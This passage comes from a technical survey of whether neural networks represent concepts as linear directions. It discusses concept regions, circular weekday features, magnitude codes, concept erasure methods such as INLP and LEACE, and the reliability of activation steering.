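$$\mathrm{TCAR}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: h(x)\in H\}|}{|X_k|},$$

which is the share of the class that falls inside the region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with CAVs on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds. The concepts included loops in digits and the colour of a bird's wings. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, the region classifiers were substantially more accurate on new examples than linear ones, especially in later layers. They use Cover's theorem to explain the larger gap in later layers, which have fewer dimensions. But the theorem is about fitting the training examples, and extra dimensions alone don't make a linear classifier more accurate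 on new ones.

The higher accuracy may not mean that the network represents the concept. For digits and birds, the class largely determines the concepts, so a flexible classifier can identify the species and predict wing colour from that, much as Hewitt and Liang's non-linear probe could identify a word and predict the label assigned to it. Giving each species a random attribute would test this explanation. If the region classifier predicted those attributes just as well, its regions would only be grouping species that were assigned the same attribute.

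Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared both scores with human annotations. For every class and concept, they took the share of the class's examples that show the concept and calculated its correlation with each score:

| Network's task | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR estimates how common a concept is in a class, which is also what the annotations measure. TCAV instead measures how the class score responds to a small step in the concept's direction. TCAR doesn't involve the rest of the network, so it would give "striped" a high score for zebras even if the network didn't use stripes to recognise them.

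Their medical example doesn't need a curved boundary. They trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of the disease, then looked in the network for the five grades that doctors use. The classifiers used a linear kernel, which draws an ordinary hyperplane, and were 90% to 100% accurate. The network's inputs included the two scores from which doctors calculate the grade.

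Representing a concept as a region may also be too simple. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted a separate vector for each picture, choosing one weight per channel so that the weighted activations reproduced the outline of, say, a car. The vectors for one concept often formed several groups, such as nearby and distant cars, and those for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A single vector averages such groups together, and a sharp boundary can't represent the overlap. However, each vector separates an object from the background of one picture, so cars on roads and cars against the sky could give different vectors even if "car" had a single direction.

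### Days of the week on a circle

When a concept has more than two values, they may have an order that no line can reproduce. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle because Monday follows Sunday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that language models arrange the days in a circle.

Suppose day number $k$ lies at $(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7))$, with Monday at $k=0$. Along the first axis, Tuesday and Sunday both lie at 0.62, and Thursday and Friday both lie at −0.90. Any other axis also puts some days out of order. "One day later" has no consistent direction either. The step from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38,0.78)$, the step from Thursday to Friday is $(0,-0.87)$, and their cosine similarity is −0.90. Yet a line can separate each day from the other six. This is the reverse of the lion and cow example, where the changes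 lay along one line but the concept wasn't separable.

Almost any set of directions can look like a multi-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues define when such a feature is *irreducible*. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. On a continuous circle, each coordinate restricts the other, so no such split exists.

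They searched for these features by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and scoring how hard each group was to split. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

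They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 and 143 of the 144 month questions. GPT-2, which also has the circles, answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly. In the larger models, they moved the activations to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations.

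The circle rules out a single direction for the day of the week, but not a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues say the feature is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane.

A model can also use the circle causally without doing arithmetic on it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model also represents months in a circle, but it finds the answer by adding six and eight with a general mechanism for base-10 addition, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. This is compatible with the circle's causal role if the circle stores the month in the question and the addition takes place elsewhere, because changing the stored month would still change the answer. The addition mechanism relies on features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so it doesn't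 support the idea of one direction per quantity either.

### Seven points or a ring

Engels and colleagues thought the circle might represent time continuously, because phrases like "very early on Tuesday" moved the activations slightly towards Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three language models and found seven separate states. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved along it at a constant speed in an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days.

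They also used sentences with 22 different clock times to look for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved them about as far. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the train departure time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction outside the plane, from late towards early, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, separate from the circle.

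When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. When both days were equally likely, the activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain.

This makes the weekday circle weaker evidence against one-dimensional features. With seven equally common points, a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the data. Under the exact definition by Engels and colleagues, the circle is reducible because these two days can be separated from the rest. One could describe the circle as seven directions from the centre, one per day, with the distance from the centre showing how certain the day is. But these directions would be far from perpendicular, since neighbours have a cosine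 similarity of about 0.62, and seven unrelated features wouldn't normally fall in calendar order.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the effects of the weekday and the preceding text are close to additive. They took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together without rotating them. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Replacing Monday with Tuesday thus moves the activations in this plane by roughly the same vector, whatever the preceding text.

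The results for weekdays, which are discrete, may not extend to circular concepts whose values shade into one another, such as colour. Part of the step-like pattern also comes from the model's output scores for the names of the days, although some of it remained without them.

### Codes that use magnitude

A plane is still a linear subspace, so a stronger counterexample would be a concept with no subspace of its own. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such a counterexample in small recurrent networks. The networks read a sequence of up to nine random symbols, one at a time, and then had to repeat it from memory. They had to store the whole sequence in one vector of activations.

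Decimal numbers show how such a code can work. The sequence 3, 7, 5 can be stored as the single number 3.75. The digits lie along the same axis and differ only in scale. To recover the sequence, one reads the 3, subtracts it, multiplies the remaining 0.75 by ten, and continues with the 7. The smallest networks do something similar with vectors. They represent a sequence roughly as

$$h=s_1e(i_1)+s_2e(i_2)+\dots,$$

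where $e(i)$ is the vector for symbol $i$ and the scale $s_j$ depends only on the position. The researchers call this an onion representation because each position is a layer at its own scale.

They tested this by trying to replace one symbol in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the edited version. One kind of edit assumed that every position has its own subspace, and another that every pair of neighbouring symbols does. The third added $s_j\big(e(B)-e(A)\big)$ to replace symbol $A$ with $B$ at position $j$. The table gives the share of edits that worked:

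| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The search for subspaces succeeded in small networks that didn't receive their own previous outputs as input. This makes it less likely that the search itself caused the failures in the other small networks.

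For the smallest networks, the result rules out separate linear subspaces as well as single directions, which refutes the strong form of the hypothesis. The representation is still largely additive, however. Changing a number's first decimal digit from 7 to 2 subtracts 0.5, whatever the other digits are, and the successful edit likewise adds a fixed vector for a given position and pair of symbols. But a linear function cannot read the symbol back. Similarly, numbers with a 7 after the decimal point lie between 0.7 and 0.8, between 1.7 and 1.8, and so on, so no single threshold picks them out. This case fits Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's distinction between embedding features linearly and reading them linearly.

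These networks are tiny and were trained on an artificial task, and the larger ones, which had room for separate subspaces, used them. The experiment shows that training can produce a magnitude code, but not how often this happens in large language models.

### When scaling changes the meaning

Magnitude can matter even when a concept does have a direction. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, point out that making an activation vector longer can change what later layers compute from it. Suppose that the next layer computes

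$$a=\max(0,\,h_1),\qquad b=\max(0,\,h_2-3).$$

The point $(1,2)$ becomes $(1,0)$. Multiplying it by three gives $(3,6)$, which becomes $(3,3)$. Scaling kept the input's direction the same but turned the output by 45°, because the longer vector crossed the second unit's threshold. Without the constant −3, scaling would not have changed the output's direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations of a hidden layer in an image classifier for a picture of a cougar, the classification changed to cheetah.

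Each unit with a ReLU divides activation space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, the units in the later layers cut the space into a huge number of flat-sided regions, or *polytopes*. Within one polytope, the same units are on throughout, so the rest of the network is a linear function plus a constant. A direction therefore has a fixed effect within each polytope but may have a different effect in another. Black and colleagues suggest treating a feature as a group of neighbouring polytopes that transform their inputs in similar ways.

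Their evidence for this view is mixed. In a trained image classifier, boundaries were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The researchers also expected the classifier's answer to change where a lengthening vector crossed many boundaries, but it often changed far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. Many of the directions they found with non-negative matrix factorisation also kept a single meaning across different polytopes.

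The polytope view challenges the assumption that a direction means the same thing at every length and from every starting point. It concerns how later layers respond to activations, not where the activations lie. It doesn't refute linear subspaces, or one-dimensional directions within a network's normal range of activations. Crossing a polytope boundary is rarely a problem for TCAV, which takes very small steps, but it can be for methods that add a large vector.

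### One concept in several settings

In image models, a concept's direction can also depend on what the picture shows. The number three can appear as a handwritten digit, three raised fingers, three dots or three spheres, which look very different. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image models on ten changes, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty. They measured whether each change had a consistent direction within one setting, such as raised fingers, and whether that direction carried over to another.

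True counterfactual pairs are hard to get from photographs, because a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and thickness. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore made approximate pairs. Within each setting, they matched every picture of a 2 with a different picture of a 3, so that the total distance between partners in activation space was as small as possible. For pair $k$, let $\Delta_k$ be the difference in activations and $\hat v_{-k}$ the average difference over all the other pairs. The *direction consistency* of a setting with $n$ pairs is

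$$\mathrm{DC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_k,\hat v_{-k}).$$

Leaving out pair $k$ keeps it from influencing the direction it's compared with. Differences that point the opposite way lower the score, so this measure is stricter than the researchers' own definition. To compare settings, they averaged the differences in one setting and measured the cosine similarity between that average and each pair's difference in the other.

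As a baseline, they replaced the pairs being tested with random pairs of pictures from all the settings and used a t-test to check whether the real score was higher. They divided the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons for each concept and model. The table shows how often the score beat the baseline:

| Change | Within a setting | Between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
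| Young → old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy → sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient → modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright → dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe → unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 → 3 | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked → raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Across all ten changes, the score beat the baseline in 99.1% of tests within a setting but 52.2% of tests between settings. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern *fragmented linearity*. They think directions carry over between settings when the visual evidence stays the same. For example, wrinkles show age on both faces and hands, but a dirty carpet and a dirty pool look quite different.

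The figures within settings are less impressive than they look. If the pictures of 2s and 3s have different average activations, the differences will on average point partly in the same direction, and with enough pictures the score will beat a baseline near zero even if it isn't close to 1. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the shared part makes up only a quarter of the squared length of a typical difference. In one supervised model, trained on labelled pictures, the scores for 2 → 3 were between 0.45 and 0.59. The concept does have a direction within each setting, but most of each difference lies outside that direction.

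The percentages between settings aren't fully comparable either. The test for age used only two settings and 74 pictures per group, while the tests for attributes such as "wet" used four to ten settings and 30 pictures per group. More settings mean a stricter threshold, and fewer pictures make a real effect harder to detect, so a failed test doesn't prove that two settings have unrelated directions.

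The type of model made a large difference. For 2 → 3, the supervised model beat the baseline in 4 of 12 comparisons between settings, while a CLIP model, which had learned to match pictures with captions, beat it in all 12. For clean → dirty, the supervised model beat the baseline in 1 of 12 and the CLIP model in 11. Captions may help because they use the same word for three fingers and three dots.

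Even so, CLIP's directions are far from identical across settings. Its scores for 2 → 3 were between 0.51 and 0.74 within settings and between 0.08 and 0.29 across them. Unrelated differences between the pictures lower both kinds of score in about the same proportion, so dividing the score across two settings by the score within one gives a rough estimate of how similar the settings' average directions are. CLIP scored 0.26 from handwritten digits to fingers and 0.74 within fingers, a ratio of 0.35, which corresponds to an angle of about 70°. For dots and spheres in SigLIP, a similar model, the ratio is about 0.7, which corresponds to about 45°.

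Models with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more consistent directions across settings, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.89 for all ten changes. Sonthalia and colleagues also used the direction from one setting to classify pictures in another, and this worked better in models whose directions agreed more.

The study is evidence against a single global direction for many visual concepts. It is not evidence against linear subspaces, since the directions for the four settings fit in a four-dimensional subspace, but this is weak support for them because any four directions would fit. In practice, a CAV for "three" made from pictures of dots may be of little use for understanding how a network handles pictures of hands. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the same problem in BERT when they distinguish dataset-level concepts from global ones.

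### Separating straight from curved

All these studies start with a particular concept. Without choosing a concept first, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) ask in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* how much of an activation vector is linear. They treat the activations that a network actually produces as a surface in activation space. The *tangent space* at a point on this surface contains the directions in which one can move a tiny distance and stay on the surface.

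If a feature has a direction $c$ and a strength $a$, its contribution to the activations is $ac$. Changing the strength moves this contribution along $c$, so $c$ is a tangent direction, and $ac$ itself points along it. A circle around the origin behaves differently. At the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ the tangent is $(-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, and

$$(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)\cdot(-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)=0.$$

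Projecting an activation vector onto its own tangent space therefore keeps linear features and removes the *normal* part, which contains curved features such as these circles.

Mackey and colleagues checked this on a small network with 16 dimensions. It had learned to add numbers modulo 53, using two circles, and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, which it stored linearly. When they kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network still reproduced the list but added no better than chance. When they kept only the normal part, it still added correctly but reproduced the list much worse.

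They then applied the method to three language models, Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA, with three to seven billion parameters. To interpret the two parts, they used a "J-lens", which estimates the words that a hidden activation will make more likely in the output. For Qwen, the tangent part alone gave better readings than the full activations on five of the six sets of tests and equally good ones on the sixth, poetry. For OLMo and LLaMA, it gave better readings on three sets, including one on multilingual text, and equally good ones on poetry. On arithmetic, the normal part gave better readings than the full activations in OLMo, while in LLaMA each part alone gave worse ones, which suggests that both parts are necessary there.

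Mackey and colleagues conclude that linear components carry most of the interpretable content. But the J-lens is a single linear map averaged over many inputs, so it is best at reading information that has the same direction across inputs. It could largely miss a curved feature, even one that is important to the model's computation.

The split is also approximate. It depends on where the origin is, since part of a circle centred elsewhere would lie in the tangent space. And it requires a continuous surface, which Gupta and colleagues did not find between the days of the week. The arithmetic results are the most informative, because the method found curved structure where earlier work had led researchers to expect it.

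### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

Supporters of the weak form can accept every counterexample here, since it covers only some features. Lee and colleagues object that this makes it unfalsifiable, and add that new models keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested. They therefore propose fixing the model, the layer, the feature and the data before making a claim. With $y(x)$ as the feature's correct value for input $x$, the feature is linearly represented if

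$$\text{some } W \text{ and } b \text{ give}\quad \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell\big(Wh(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error allowed. The claim that the model uses the representation is separate, and testing it requires an intervention.

This proposal works well for Othello-GPT. If $\varepsilon$ allows 5% errors, the linear probes' results count against the claim for black and white discs and support it for "mine" and "yours". Changing the labels would not rescue the first claim, because it would produce a different claim. The proposal also gives a definite answer for the four striped and plain animals, since no linear function can classify them all correctly.

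But the proposed definition counts the day of the week as linearly represented, even though the survey by Lee and colleagues lists the circle of days as a non-linear representation. The definition allows $y(x)$ to be a list of numbers, so $y(x)$ can be the position of day $k$ on a circle, $(\cos(2\pi k/7),\sin(2\pi k/7))$. Engels and colleagues located the circle with exactly this kind of linear map.

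The definition requires that a linear function can read the feature, but it doesn't require a consistent direction or additivity. For example, "three" could count as linearly represented across dots, fingers and digits even if each setting had its own direction, as long as one hyperplane separated all the 2s from all the 3s. The definition also doesn't require a comparison with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang found that probes can do well on such a network, so a claim could meet the definition even if the network had learned nothing. A test therefore has to specify which of the four claims it addresses and what baseline the result should beat, as well as the model, layer, feature and data.

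The weak form, that some concepts are linear directions, is also not quite as empty as Lee and colleagues suggest. Counterexamples can't refute it, but a single genuine linear direction proves it, just as one black swan proves that some swans are black. If the linear directions already found are genuine, the weak form is true. But it gives no reason to expect a direction for the next concept, and people need such a reason when they fit a CAV.

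A more useful hypothesis would be general enough to guide practice, covering more than one feature in one layer of one model, but specific enough to test. For example, researchers could predict that, in a named group of models, the direction for each concept on a list will carry over between settings in at least 90% of cases. Sonthalia and colleagues' result of 52.2%, for ten concepts and 46 models, would have counted heavily against such a prediction.

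## Changing a network's behaviour by adding or removing a direction

Probes, concept regions and tangent spaces describe where a network's activations lie, but not what the later layers do with them. A network can carry information that it never uses, such as the stripes on the cup in the opening example. To test whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers edit the activations $h(x)$ in one layer, run the rest of the network on the edited activations and see how the output changes.

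### Small steps, large steps and projections

TCAV takes an infinitely small step, since its sensitivity is the slope of the class score at $h(x)$. *Steering* takes a step of finite size by replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Projection* removes a direction instead. If $v$ has length one,

$$h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

has no component along $v$ and keeps everything at right angles to it.

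The slope can be a poor guide to a large step. Take the plain cup at $(1,2)$ and the stripe direction $v=(0.6,0.8)$, and suppose that the rest of the network computes

$$y=\max(0,h_1)-2\max(0,h_2-6).$$

| $\alpha$ | $h+\alpha v$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,2)$ | 1 |
| 2.5 | $(2.5,4)$ | 2.5 |
| 5 | $(4,6)$ | 4 |
| 8 | $(5.8,8.4)$ | 1 |
| 10 | $(7,10)$ | −1 |

The slope at the start is 0.6, so TCAV would show that stripes raise the output. The output does rise until $\alpha=5$, where the activations match those of the real striped cup. Beyond that point the second term switches on and the output falls. Someone who tried only $\alpha=10$ would conclude that stripes lower the output.

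Projection moves both the plain cup and the striped cup to $(-0.32,0.24)$, so the later layers give the same output for both. That output is 0, whereas the plain cup originally gave 1, so projection doesn't turn a striped cup into a plain one. Perhaps no picture produces such activations. Setting the projection to its average over the dataset, rather than to zero, keeps the result closer to ordinary activations.

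### Removing what a linear classifier can find

A single projection may not fully remove a concept, so *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative null-space projection* (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept and projects all the activations onto the classifier's null space, the points where $w\cdot h=0$. It then repeats both steps, training a new classifier on the projected activations each time.

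The earlier example of a filter and a pattern shows why one round can fail. The concept moved the activations along $p=(1,0)$, while the best classifier had weights proportional to $(1,-0.8)$ and was right 80% of the time. After the classifier's direction is projected out, the two groups' averages differ by about $(0.39,0.49)$, and a new classifier is right 59% of the time. A second round would delete the only dimension left. Removing $p$ instead makes the averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this approach on word vectors, with gender as the concept. One projection along the difference between the averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

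Each round of INLP guarantees only that the classifier just trained can no longer detect the concept. Researchers stop when new classifiers do hardly better than always guessing the most common label, but this does not prove that no other classifier could do better.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't need

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to compare the information probes can find in a model with the information the model uses. They removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still produced the right word. Accuracy before the removal was about 94%, because the model could see the word it had to produce. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

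| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

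A probe could identify the ends of phrases well, but removing that information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in the model's accuracy, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. The last row provides very little evidence, because deleting 738 of 768 dimensions breaks the model whichever dimensions they are.

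BERT may still use information about where phrases end. When the model had to guess a hidden word, removing the directions that encode this information lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Earlier layers may also have used the information before it reached the last layer.

INLP removes only the information that linear classifiers can find, and later layers may recover the rest. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. It fell by 17 to 46 points when they removed the information from the upper half of the network.

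### Erasure with a proof

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss, exactly when every group has the same average activations. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

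$$r(h)=h-\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,p,\qquad w\propto\Sigma^{-1}p,\quad w\cdot p=1,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the activations. It therefore measures the concept with the filter $w$ and subtracts it along the pattern $p$. In the two-unit example, this replaces the first unit's activation with the best linear estimate from the second. With equal groups, the mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting the first unit to its average.

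The four animals from the previous section show the limits of this guarantee. The striped and plain animals have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing, and a later non-linear layer can still tell them apart. A linear classifier can also still get three of the four right by separating the tiger from the rest, because the proof covers convex losses and not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks positive examples above negative ones. A linear score can still be informative by that measure when the averages are equal.

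The effects of removing a concept are easier to interpret when the edit is smaller. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove information about 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and classifiers could still detect parts of speech afterwards. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Probes detected parts of speech best in earlier layers.

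The paper also erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models. It measured the damage in bits per byte, which rise as a model gets worse at predicting text. LLaMA-7B scored 0.69 both before the edit and after removing random directions, and 1.73 after LEACE. An older method that also equalises the averages, but ignores correlations between activations, raised the score to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 for guessing from word frequencies. Much of the older method's damage must therefore have come from losing other information, and some of LEACE's may have too. Removing random directions is also a weak control, because they usually carry much less of the variation in the activations than a common concept's directions do.

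### What a successful push shows

In the best-known demonstration of adding a direction, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

If adding a direction changes a network's output, the direction is sufficient to move the output, but this doesn't show that the network normally encodes the concept only there. Suppose that two units are each 1 for striped pictures and 0 for plain ones, and that the output is the larger of the two. Adding $(1,0)$ to the activations for a plain picture raises the output from 0 to 1. Removing $(1,0)$ from the activations for a striped picture leaves the output at 1, because the second unit is still 1. A removal without effect therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't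 use the direction.

Amplifying a feature may also make it far stronger than it is in any ordinary text, and the later layers may then respond in ways they otherwise never would.

### When steering fails

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often steering works. The researchers tried to add 150 harmless concepts, such as emojis, capital letters or the manner of a caring friend, to the answers of three language models with about two to three billion parameters each. A judging model labelled each of 1.4 million answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and showed the concept. Increasing the strength $\alpha$ first made successes more common and then made the text incoherent, as in the worked example.

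Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. These figures include many values of $\alpha$ that were too low or too high, so tuning $\alpha$ for each case can give better results. But the useful range of $\alpha$ varied greatly between concepts. Formatting concepts such as emojis were the hardest to add in every model, although they are easy to spot in text.

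Fan and colleagues tested both a difference between averages (a pattern) and a classifier's weights (a filter). The pattern did better in one model, at 18.7% against 10.7%, and slightly worse in the other two. The comparison is rough because they tried different strengths for each. Still, the results don't show a general advantage for the pattern, even though it had come closer to the true differences between images in *Navigating Neural Space*.

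They also compared the activations with and without steering over the first few words of an answer. A classifier could use these comparisons to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong, with an F1 score of about 0.7 on concepts outside its training data. The direction of the shift in activations was more informative than its size.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour, such as preferring 100 dollars in a week to 10 dollars now, in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The vectors worked on average, but they pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. The training examples give some indication, before any steering, of how reliable a vector will be.

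Braun made each steering vector $s$ by averaging the differences $\Delta_k$ between pairs of examples with and without the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, which is the claim of one consistent direction. Braun also reports the average length of the differences divided by the length of $s$. If all the differences have the same length $\ell$, this ratio gives their average cosine similarity with $s$:

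$$\frac1n\sum_k\frac{\Delta_k\cdot s}{\ell\,\|s\|}=\frac{s\cdot s}{\ell\,\|s\|}=\frac{\|s\|}{\ell}.$$

The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable, which implies cosines of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, the direction accounts for only about a quarter of a typical difference's squared length.

A second predictor was how well the positive and negative examples separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour has no good linear approximation. But in another of Braun's experiments, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely without improving steering. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the prompts' shared wording. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities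 from 0.07 to 0.86 but performed about equally well on average, so a vector's success doesn't show that it is the one direction the model itself uses for that behaviour.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked at the later layers instead. Billa steered language models towards particular next words, such as "Paris". In Gemma-2-2B, a classifier was more than 93% accurate in every layer, but steering the early layers had no effect. Its high accuracy even in the first layer suggests that it relied partly on the words of the question.

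The *logit lens* was a better predictor of steering's effect. It applies the model's final output weights to the activations of an earlier layer and checks whether the right word scores highest. For 24 concepts in five models, the rank correlation between the lens's best accuracy and the strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Among concepts for which the lens found the right word at least some of the time, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones. With a step in layer 22, Gemma completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same kind of step in the middle layer had no effect.

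The logit lens is well suited to this task because it measures how directly a layer's activations point to output words. Directions for broader behaviours may work through computation in later layers, and Braun steered a 32-layer model successfully from layer 13. Billa suggests that concepts the lens can't read may need non-linear methods, and gives the Golden Gate Bridge feature as a possible example. However, amplifying a sparse autoencoder's feature also adds a fixed vector to the activations, and only the detection of the feature is non-linear.

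The same vector can also work on one input and fail on another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) attributes this to overlapping concepts. In tests of 100 concepts in two models, Gao found a central axis along which the concept changes, surrounded by sideways directions that bring the concept out quickly for some inputs and slowly for others. The axis alone isn't enough to predict which sideways directions will help. A stronger sideways push made the concept appear sooner, but the text also broke down sooner.

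### Separating concepts that occur together

A vector that adds one concept can also add others that are correlated with it. Suppose that neckties have the true direction $(1,0)$ and moustaches $(0,1)$, and that moustaches are 50 percentage points more common in photographs with neckties than in those without. The difference between the average activations for photographs with and without neckties is then $(1,0.5)$. If neckties are likewise 50 percentage points more common in photographs with moustaches, the difference for moustaches is $(0.5,1)$. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and adding the necktie vector also adds 0.5 times the true moustache direction.

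Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, pull such vectors apart. They fit the vectors for all the concepts together and add the penalty

$$\alpha\,\|CC^{\top}-I\|^2,$$

where each row of $C$ is one concept vector and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the penalty. Off the diagonal, $CC^{\top}$ contains the dot products between different vectors, so the penalty is smallest when they are all perpendicular. In the example, moving the two vectors apart by equal amounts gives back $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

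The test used photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. In a model that generates faces, the original "necktie" vector also added moustaches and eyeglasses, while the separated one added only the necktie. The evidence for this is a few example pictures.

In a second test, Erogullari and colleagues measured the damage from removing a direction. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on it. They also added white boxes to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. They then subtracted the timestamp's direction whenever the classifier ran, which required no retraining, unlike the earlier corrections with pattern vectors. Subtracting the original vector slightly improved accuracy on stamped pictures but sharply reduced it on clean ones. With the separated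 vector, the classifier did well on both.

The method works if the network's own directions are perpendicular. If they aren't, the penalty forces the vectors away from those directions, and a very large penalty produces perpendicular vectors that no longer detect their concepts. To prevent this, Erogullari and colleagues monitor how well each vector still ranks pictures with its concept above those without it. The vectors for some concepts, such as "young", got worse on this measure.

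### Straight paths through empty regions

Steering can fail even when both ends of the step are ordinary activations. Suppose a network represents an object's position along a semicircle from $(1,0)$ through $(0,1)$ to $(-1,0)$. The straight path between the two ends passes through $(0,0)$, which is one unit from every valid position. Training has not prepared the network to process activations there.

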